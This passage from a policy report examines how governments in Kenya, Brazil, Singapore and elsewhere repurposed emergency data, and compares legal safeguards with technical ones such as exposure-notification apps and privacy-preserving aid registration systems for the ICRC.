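In December 2016, more than 21 months after the directive, Justice Isaac Lenaola ruled that it violated the privacy of the children and the people around them. He did not order the government to destroy the data it had collected. *High Court declares Uhuru directive on HIV school data illegal* (Kakah, 2016) reports that he told the health minister and the National AIDS Control Council to replace the names with codes and store the data so that it would not publicly link children to their HIV status.

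Coding makes a leak less harmful, but someone still holds the key to the codes. KELIN lists the case as concluded, and there seems to be no public report of anyone inspecting the coded files. As with MTN in Ghana, the clearest protection came from a record-holder who refused to cooperate before a court had ruled, and her refusal protected only the children in her care.

### Kenya's identity numbers

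Kenya's national identity scheme shows how one government acted after losing in court, although the scheme was not a response to an emergency. In 2019 the government registered tens of millions of people for Huduma Namba, a single number to link their dealings with the state. A court ruled in January 2020 that the scheme could go ahead if the government first put a comprehensive legal framework in place. On 18 November 2020 the government announced the Huduma Namba cards anyway, without a data protection impact assessment, a study of privacy risks required before a system is built.

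The Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai challenged the rollout of Kenya's digital ID cards. In *Republic v Joe Mucheru* (2021), the High Court quashed the rollout and ordered a data protection impact assessment. The court took 11 months to rule. By then the government had spent about $90 million and issued more than 10 million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*.

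The judgment matters for emergency data because the court applied Kenya's 2019 data protection law to data the government had collected before the law took effect. Privacy International's *Data Protection Impact Assessments and ID systems* highlights this point. Many countries gathered epidemic data before they had a working privacy law. If other courts follow the same reasoning, governments can't defend later uses of that data by arguing that they collected it before the law existed.

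The ruling didn't change how Kenya's government introduced its next scheme. A new administration replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba, which also gives each person a number and adds a central population register. The High Court paused it because the government had again skipped the assessment, according to the University of Copenhagen's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. A judge lifted the pause in early 2024, and the government then issued the cards. Kenya's courts were independent enough to stop flagship projects twice, but the litigants had to start again each time.

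### Brazil's suspension within a week

Brazil's Supreme Court acted much faster. On 17 April 2020 President Jair Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. The measure required phone companies to give the national statistics agency, IBGE, the names, phone numbers and addresses of all their customers. The agency could no longer send interviewers to people's doors, so it wanted to survey them by phone.

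The measure contained safeguards that Ghana's order lacked. It barred IBGE from passing the data to other bodies, required it to delete the data after the emergency, and called for a report on the privacy risks, though the report would come only after the transfer. The Brazilian bar association and four political parties challenged the measure, and on 24 April Justice Rosa Weber suspended it. She ordered IBGE not to ask for the data, to cancel any request it had made and to notify the phone companies immediately. The full court upheld the suspension by ten votes to one in early May, and the measure lapsed that August.

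The judges objected that the measure didn't explain clearly how the agency would use the data or why it needed so much of it, and that it lacked protection against leaks and misuse. A survey needs a sample of a few hundred thousand phone numbers at most, so demanding data on every customer in the country is hard to justify. In the measure's defense, a statistics agency without current phone numbers can't measure unemployment in a lockdown, and IBGE had a long record of keeping answers confidential.

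This is the strongest legal limit among the four countries because the court acted before the agency could build a register. It is weaker evidence about policing, because the government had asked for the data for statistics and nobody showed that a security service wanted it. Brazil also has strong courts and a bar association able to file a case within days, so its experience may not apply to a state without them.

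### Singapore's promise and its law

Singapore had enough staff, money and working courts, but its promised limit on the use of contact-tracing data did not hold. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the contact-tracing app TraceTogether, assured the public that its data would be used only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 another minister, answering a question in Parliament, said that police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand records for an investigation. Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not been thinking of the code when he gave his assurance. Police had already used the power once, in a murder case.

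Parliament passed a law on 2 February, less than a month after the disclosure, that restricts police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. Anyone who misuses the data faces a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. The law takes precedence over the Criminal Procedure Code and requires public bodies to delete the data once the minister decides that contact tracers no longer need it.

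The promise failed its first test, when police asked for the data and got it. The law has had no publicly known test, because nobody has reported police being refused the data for a lesser crime. It also explicitly allowed uses that the minister had ruled out, although people had installed the app relying on his assurance. Its supporters could answer that few people would want a murder to go unsolved to protect a Bluetooth log, which is a reasonable argument for writing the exception into the law before people sign up.

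When the government shut down the system in February 2023, it said it had deleted the data except records linked to the murder case, which it would keep indefinitely. As with South Africa's health department, the assurance that the data had been deleted came from the body that held it.

### What a statute adds to a promise

The assurances in Singapore and Western Australia both failed because a minister's statement does not change the legal powers of the police. An official who receives a valid demand for records can't refuse it by citing the statement. A statute that names the police and overrides their general powers gives the official grounds to refuse, and a criminal penalty adds a personal reason to do so.

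| Rule | When it ends | Outside overseer | Penalty in the rule itself | Use by police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's promise, 2020 | No date | None | None | Ruled out in words, but legal under existing powers |
| Ghana's order, 2020 | No date | None | None | Open to state agencies in any emergency |
| Brazil's measure, 2020 | Deletion after the emergency | None | None | Barred, since the agency couldn't share the data |
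| South Africa's regulation, 2020 | Six weeks after the state of disaster | Retired judge | None | Barred unless needed to fight COVID-19 |
| Singapore's law, 2021 | When the minister decides | None | Fine or prison | Seven categories of serious crime |

An expiry date forces a government to act if it wants to keep an emergency order in force. Ghana's order had none, so a private lawyer had to spend years in court to remove part of it. If the order had lapsed after 90 days, the government would have had to renew it publicly, or phone companies could have stopped sending records without a lawsuit. This makes an expiry date the easiest safeguard for a state with few inspectors. But it doesn't remove copies that agencies already hold, and it is weak if the government controls the date, as in South Africa, where the deadline moved with every extension of the disaster. Israel's tracing law was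 stricter because each authorisation ran out after at most 21 days.

An overseer needs to be independent of the body it checks, which Ghana's NCA was not, and it needs to publish what it finds. Australia wrote rules for its COVIDSafe app into its Privacy Act, and the privacy commissioner's office inspected the agencies that held the data. In *COVIDSafe Assessment 4*, the office found a high risk because the administrator had done nothing to prevent use of registration data that it couldn't delete immediately. Its *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022* lists 43 lesser risks in how state and territory health authorities handled the data, and describes a further check on deletion when the scheme ended. These reports let outsiders see what went wrong. South Africa's regulator has published nothing similar about the tracing database.

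A penalty depends on someone being willing to impose it on the government. In South Africa, the regulator must also first issue an enforcement notice, which has the force of a court order. It can fine a body up to 10 million rand only if the body disobeys the notice (Tlakula, 2024, *Information Regulator Shares Outcomes of Complaints Investigated and Assessments Conducted*), so a department that misuses data and then complies is not fined.

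Timing matters more than any of these features. Brazil's judges took a week and prevented the transfer, while judges in Ghana and Kenya took between 11 and 22 months, by which time officials had already collected data. A court that can't decide a case quickly can still suspend an order until it does. This needs one judge and no technical staff, so many states with little administrative capacity could do it, provided that the government obeys.

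### Where security agencies are exempt

Even a good privacy law may not cover the agencies most likely to repurpose emergency data. Ghana's Data Protection Act of 2012 exempts processing for public order, public safety and national security. Kenya's 2019 law exempts processing necessary for national security or the public interest, and Brazil's exempts processing for public security, defence and criminal investigation. South Africa's law is stricter because it exempts security and policing only as far as other legislation provides adequate safeguards.

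Newer laws follow the same pattern. In November 2025, India's government issued the rules that bring its 2023 Digital Personal Data Protection Act into operation, with most duties starting 18 months later. The act lets the central government exempt state bodies entirely, on grounds that include the security of the state and public order. An exempted police force would have no duties under the act to someone like Masood, who sued over his photograph in Hyderabad. Vietnam's data protection law, in force since 1 January 2026, allows processing without consent in emergencies, to counter threats to national security and to fight crime. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is in charge of enforcing it.

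There is a case for some exemption. Police can't ask a suspect for permission to read his phone records, or tell him during the investigation that they have read them. But this justifies exempting particular steps in a particular investigation, under a warrant, rather than an entire agency. Machine learning makes this difference more important, because an exemption that lawmakers wrote with one suspect's file in mind also covers a request for the whole register, which software can now search with little extra work.

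An agency exempt from one transparency duty can remain subject to other oversight. A minister excused South Africa's State Security Agency from compiling the manual of records that other public bodies must produce, but the Information Regulator still investigated a complaint that the agency had refused to disclose some of its spending.

Under a general privacy law with a broad security exemption, a health official who receives a request from a security service has to take the service's word that the exemption applies. Rules written for a single database can avoid this problem altogether. South Africa's regulation barred everyone from disclosing tracing data except to fight the virus, and made no exception for the police. Singapore's law made exceptions but listed them. Under either rule, the official can look up whether the request is allowed.

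## Technical limits: decentralised apps, local biometrics and deletion

A law can help an official refuse a police request only if the police respect it. The Taliban had no reason to follow the privacy rules of the government they had overthrown, and the Houthis took computers from UN offices. Some engineers have therefore tried to build protection into the system, either by never gathering the data in one place or by storing it in a form that a thief can't read.

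### How exposure notification works

In April 2020 Google and Apple announced a joint system that warns people who have been near someone with COVID-19. Health ministries could build their own apps on top of it. Hoepman (2021), in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, explains how it works:

1. Each day the phone generates a random key. From that key it computes a new code every 10 to 20 minutes, using a published formula.
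2. The phone broadcasts its current code over Bluetooth. Phones nearby store the code, along with the signal strength as a rough measure of distance.
3. Each phone keeps its own keys and the codes it has heard, and deletes both after 14 days.
4. If the owner tests positive and agrees, the app uploads the phone's own keys for the past 14 days to the health ministry's server. The codes it heard from other people's phones stay on the phone.
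5. Every other phone regularly downloads the newly uploaded keys, recomputes the codes and looks for them among those it has heard. If two phones were close for long enough, the app warns its owner. The ministry isn't told.

The server therefore holds only random keys from people who reported a positive test. Unless the ministry separately records who uploaded which key, police who demanded the file would get no names and no record of who met whom. Singapore's TraceTogether also used changing codes, but its health authorities could turn them back into phone numbers, so police could request data that identified people.

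South Africa's COVID Alert app ran on the Google and Apple system. According to Donnelly, the app's codes changed every 10 minutes, stayed on the phone for 14 days and left it only if an infected user chose to upload them. The health department had no record of users' contacts to hand over.

It did have other records, though, including the names and phone locations in the separate tracing database. About 28,000 community health workers also went door to door looking for people with symptoms, and used a different app, Covid Connect, to send household details, symptoms and map coordinates to a central database. They reportedly screened more than 11 million people, about a fifth of the population. COVID Alert protected only the information that passed through it, so South Africans had to rely on the regulations and the judge to protect the rest.

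### Who controls the switch

Hoepman's main objection is that Google and Apple put the system into the phone's operating system. A user can delete an app, but can only switch this function off. The two companies decide which apps may use it, and outsiders can't easily check how the companies generate the keys or whether they collect them.

The design also doesn't force an app to keep its results on the phone. An app has to detect a match to warn its owner, and nothing technical stops it from sending the match and the owner's identity to a server. Hoepman describes how a government could exploit this by placing a cheap Bluetooth transmitter outside a meeting place, listing the transmitter's key as "infected", and having a compromised app report every phone that had passed by. The same method could show who had been near a journalist's source. Google and Apple limit an app to about six checks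 a day, but Google allowed approved test accounts on Android a million checks a day.

This attack requires a compromised app that people have installed, and either approval from Google or Apple or pressure on them. A weak state would find it much easier to order its phone companies to hand over location records, as Ghana did. The risk is greater from a state with leverage over Google and Apple, and Hoepman points out that both have given way to China on other matters. People in a country with weak courts may be better protected by the two foreign companies' veto than by local law, though they have no way to make the companies use it.

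Hoepman's examples of actual misuse are Australia's COVIDSafe and Singapore's TraceTogether, both of which sent data to a central server. The paper describes no case of a government using the Google and Apple system for policing. It dates from January 2021, less than a year after the companies announced the system, so it can't show whether any government did so later.

The benefit to public health is disputed. Early modelling suggested that tracing by phone could slow the virus, but only under strong assumptions. Bluetooth signal strength is also a poor guide to distance. Researchers cited by Donnelly doubted that such apps were viable in South Africa, where many people have no smartphone. The privacy protections make the benefit harder to measure, since a ministry can't see whom the app warned or whether they then got tested. They also keep epidemiologists from learning where infections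 happen, which is a real loss, although Australia's COVIDSafe app collected data centrally and gained little from it.

### Biometrics on a card

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works in war zones, has had a policy on biometrics since 2019. *Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) reports that the policy requires the agency to store biometric data on a device the recipient holds whenever possible, and that it treats a central database as highly risky. A card can compare its owner's finger with the stored print, so staff at the aid counter never need a copy.

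Most of the ICRC's aid distribution still relies on paper, and anyone who takes a paper list can read every name on it. Wang and colleagues worked with the ICRC's data protection office to design a card that replaces the list. At registration, staff check that a household is eligible and load its entitlement, such as five bags of rice a month, onto one or more cards. All the household's cards share a secret number.

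At the counter, the card combines the secret number with the number of the current distribution round to produce a tag. Every card in the household produces the same tag for that round, so staff can see if anyone in the household has already collected the rice. The next round's tag looks unrelated, so staff can't use the tags to follow a household from month to month. The card also signs a sealed record of the amount. An auditor can add up the sealed records and compare the total with the warehouse's stock without learning who received what.

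If someone loses a card, the agency puts the household's cancellation number on a blocklist and issues new cards. Each card must read the whole blocklist at every visit. With 512 entries this took 3.3 seconds, and the whole exchange took less than five. Reading time grows in proportion to the list, so 5,000 entries would take more than half a minute. With several distribution points, the points must also exchange their used tags, by internet or on a USB stick, or each household must use only one point.

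The card doesn't protect the data held at the registration office. Staff there must know who people are to judge whether they qualify, and they keep a record linking each household to its cancellation number. Soldiers who seized the office could still get names, but they couldn't use the record to trace a household's visits, and they would find no fingerprints.

*A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that lets a household spend an aid budget in ordinary shops. The ICRC didn't want to use banks, because they have to check their customers against government lists and report those who appear on them. Distributing cash instead would endanger staff, who would have to move large amounts of it through conflict zones.

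Several cards share each budget but can't communicate, so the balances sit in an encrypted file that the shops can reach. If a card requested only its own balance, the shop could tell which household it belonged to. In the simplest version, the card therefore downloads the entire file, changes one entry, re-encrypts everything and sends it back. This takes under 10 seconds for up to 2,000 households and nearly 20 for about 8,000. A more complicated method that reads only part of the file becomes faster at about 35,000 households, but Luvison and colleagues think programmes of that size need better cards. The shops need a connection, and only one card can use the file at a time. Every card also holds the key to the file, so anyone who extracted it from a stolen card could read the balances.

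### Catching people who register twice

A card can't stop someone from registering twice, because they can leave the first card at home. To catch duplicates, staff have to compare each newcomer with everyone already registered, which is the strongest argument for a central database. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) cites estimates that as many as 15% of registrations are duplicates. At that rate, a programme with 100,000 registrations could be paying for 15,000 extra rations while other people go without.

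The alternatives to biometrics also have problems. EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) point out in *Janus* that people who flee often leave their papers behind, that some governments refuse to issue papers to certain groups, and that village leaders can't remember over long periods who has registered. A central record also lets refugees who have lost everything recover their entitlement with just a fingerprint, and UNHCR has to reassure its donors. These are good reasons to check for duplicates, but they don't show that an agency needs to be able to read the fingerprints it checks.

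Janus, designed with the ICRC, reports only whether a newcomer is already registered. In one version, software splits each fingerprint or iris record into two sets of random-looking numbers. The registration office keeps one set and a second ICRC office, such as the Geneva headquarters, keeps the other. Their computers compute the answer together without sharing their numbers. In another version, the registration office stores encrypted records and headquarters holds the key. A third version keeps the records in a protected part of a processor, which answers only queries that headquarters has approved.

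| Version of Janus | People already registered | Time per newcomer, four fingerprints | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split records | 1,000 | 52 seconds | 2.4 GB |
| Encrypted records | 8,000 | 4.4 seconds | 155 MB |
| Protected processor | 8,000 | Under 0.05 seconds | Under 1 KB |

The fastest version is also the easiest to attack, since researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors. EdalatNejad and colleagues recommend encrypted records for larger programmes. A typical ICRC programme has between 1,000 and 10,000 recipients, but more than a million refugees live in Bangladesh's camps. If computing time and data transfer grow in proportion to the number of people registered, checking one newcomer there would take about nine minutes on the same processor and transfer some 19 GB of data, so UNHCR could not simply adopt the system as it is.

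Reducing false matches also has drawbacks. If a scanner wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, a newcomer checked against 10,000 people has a 63% chance of being refused by mistake. Requiring four fingers to match lowers that risk to about one in 10,000, even if each finger is wrongly matched 1% of the time, provided the errors are independent. But staff must then scan four fingers from everyone, and more people who register twice will go undetected. The ICRC accepts this because it considers wrongly refusing aid to a hungry person worse than giving it to someone who cheats.

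Soldiers who captured the registration office could not get a list of names or readable fingerprints from Janus. They could still bring a suspect to the scanner and learn whether that person had received aid, until headquarters cut the office off. Headquarters could do that only if it knew about the capture, and it might not notice an intelligence officer who joined the staff undercover.

xDup does a similar job for separate agencies working in the same area, using names and birth dates instead of biometrics. Some agencies now scramble each record with a standard formula and compare the results. Anyone who knows a person's name and birth date can apply the same formula and check whether that person is on the list. One misspelling also produces a completely different result, so the agencies miss duplicates. xDup converts similar records into similar strings of numbers and compares those in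 encrypted form, so that an agency learns only which of its newcomers seem to be on another agency's list. Rausch and colleagues designed it for programmes of up to about 100,000 people and batches of about 2,000 newcomers. A run at its target size took three hours and missed 0.6% of duplicates.

Agency representatives then compare the full records of each suspected duplicate by hand. Rausch and colleagues aim to flag no more than one newcomer in 1,000 wrongly, so a batch of 2,000 would expose about two innocent people's details to other agencies. A local official who took control of one agency's office could also submit invented registrations to learn whether particular people were on another agency's list. The only defence against this is to limit the number of queries.

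All four aid systems are prototypes, and none of the papers describes use in the field. EdalatNejad and colleagues measured speed with random data, and Rausch and colleagues used invented records. This avoided testing on real refugees, but the results do not show how well the systems would work with worn fingerprints and dusty scanners.

### Whether anyone can check a deletion

*COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Mobile Apps* (2020), a guide for officials, recommended that users be able to see what data an app had stored and confirm its deletion after the deadline, because developers' promises were insufficient. It also favoured open-source software, which lets outside experts read the code. If an app keeps its data on the phone, a specialist can buy the same model and look for old records. Published code is less useful for checking a server, because outsiders can't tell whether the server is running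 that code.

An inspector can confirm that a file has gone from one machine, but can't rule out copies elsewhere. Copies may survive in nightly backups, in a contractor's system or in a spreadsheet that someone saved to a laptop. The original owner of a register also can't delete copies that others hold. If UNHCR erased its records of the Rohingya, Myanmar would still have its list. Removing the machines, as the US reportedly did with Afghanistan's payroll servers, also leaves any copies stored elsewhere.

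Splitting or encrypting the records in advance makes deletion much more effective. If the ICRC destroyed its headquarters' half of the Janus records, every copy of the other half would become useless, including copies it didn't know about. Headquarters and the registration office can also regularly replace their halves with new matching ones, so that a half stolen from one office in January can't be combined with a half stolen from the other in June. Outsiders would still have to trust that headquarters had kept no copy of its half, but they would need to check only one office instead of every laptop in the field.

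De-identification is a weaker safeguard than deletion. South Africa's regulation set no date for destroying the de-identified version of its tracing database. Donnelly cites a 2013 study in which four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of people in anonymous phone-location data. A file that seemed safe in 2020 may become identifiable as re-identification methods improve, including through AI agents. South Africa's privacy law also doesn't cover data that counts as de-identified, so nobody has a duty to check it again. Donnelly recommends still treating such data as personal, which would keep the law's duties in force.

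Each half of a split record is, on its own, random numbers with no pattern to find, so better software doesn't weaken the record in the same way. Encrypted records lie somewhere in between. EdalatNejad and colleagues wanted biometric data to stay safe for 20 to 30 years, and nobody can promise that an encryption method will last that long.

### What a soldier with the server could learn

| System | What its captor learns | Price of the protection |
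|---|---|---|
| Central biometric register | Everyone's name, face and fingerprints | None |
| Exposure notification server | Random keys from people who reported a positive test | Officials can't see who met whom, or where |
| Aid card, at the distribution point | Amounts handed out and tags without names | Blocklists, and tags to exchange between sites |
| Shopping card, at the shop | The amount of each sale and an encrypted file of balances | A constant connection and slow purchases in large programmes |
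| Janus, at the registration office | Yes or no about people brought to the scanner, until headquarters stops answering | Heavy data traffic and several scans per person |
| xDup, at one agency's office | That agency's own list, and whether people the captor names are on another's | Checks by hand and some missed duplicates |

A new government is harder to guard against than a soldier because it can change the system as well as search it. These designs protect the data that people have already given, but a new government could order everyone to register again on its own terms, or replace an app that protects privacy with an intrusive one.

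Janus and xDup also depend on a headquarters beyond the reach of whoever controls the local office. The ICRC has one in Switzerland, along with legal immunity from demands for its data. A welfare ministry has neither. If two ministries each held half of a fingerprint register, one president could order both to hand over their halves.

An outside agency that shares a register with a government could hold half of each record, so that the government could not search the register alone. In Bangladesh, for example, the government could then check passport applicants against the refugee register only if UNHCR agreed to each search. That gives the government a strong reason to refuse this arrangement, and it also decides whether UNHCR may work in the camps.
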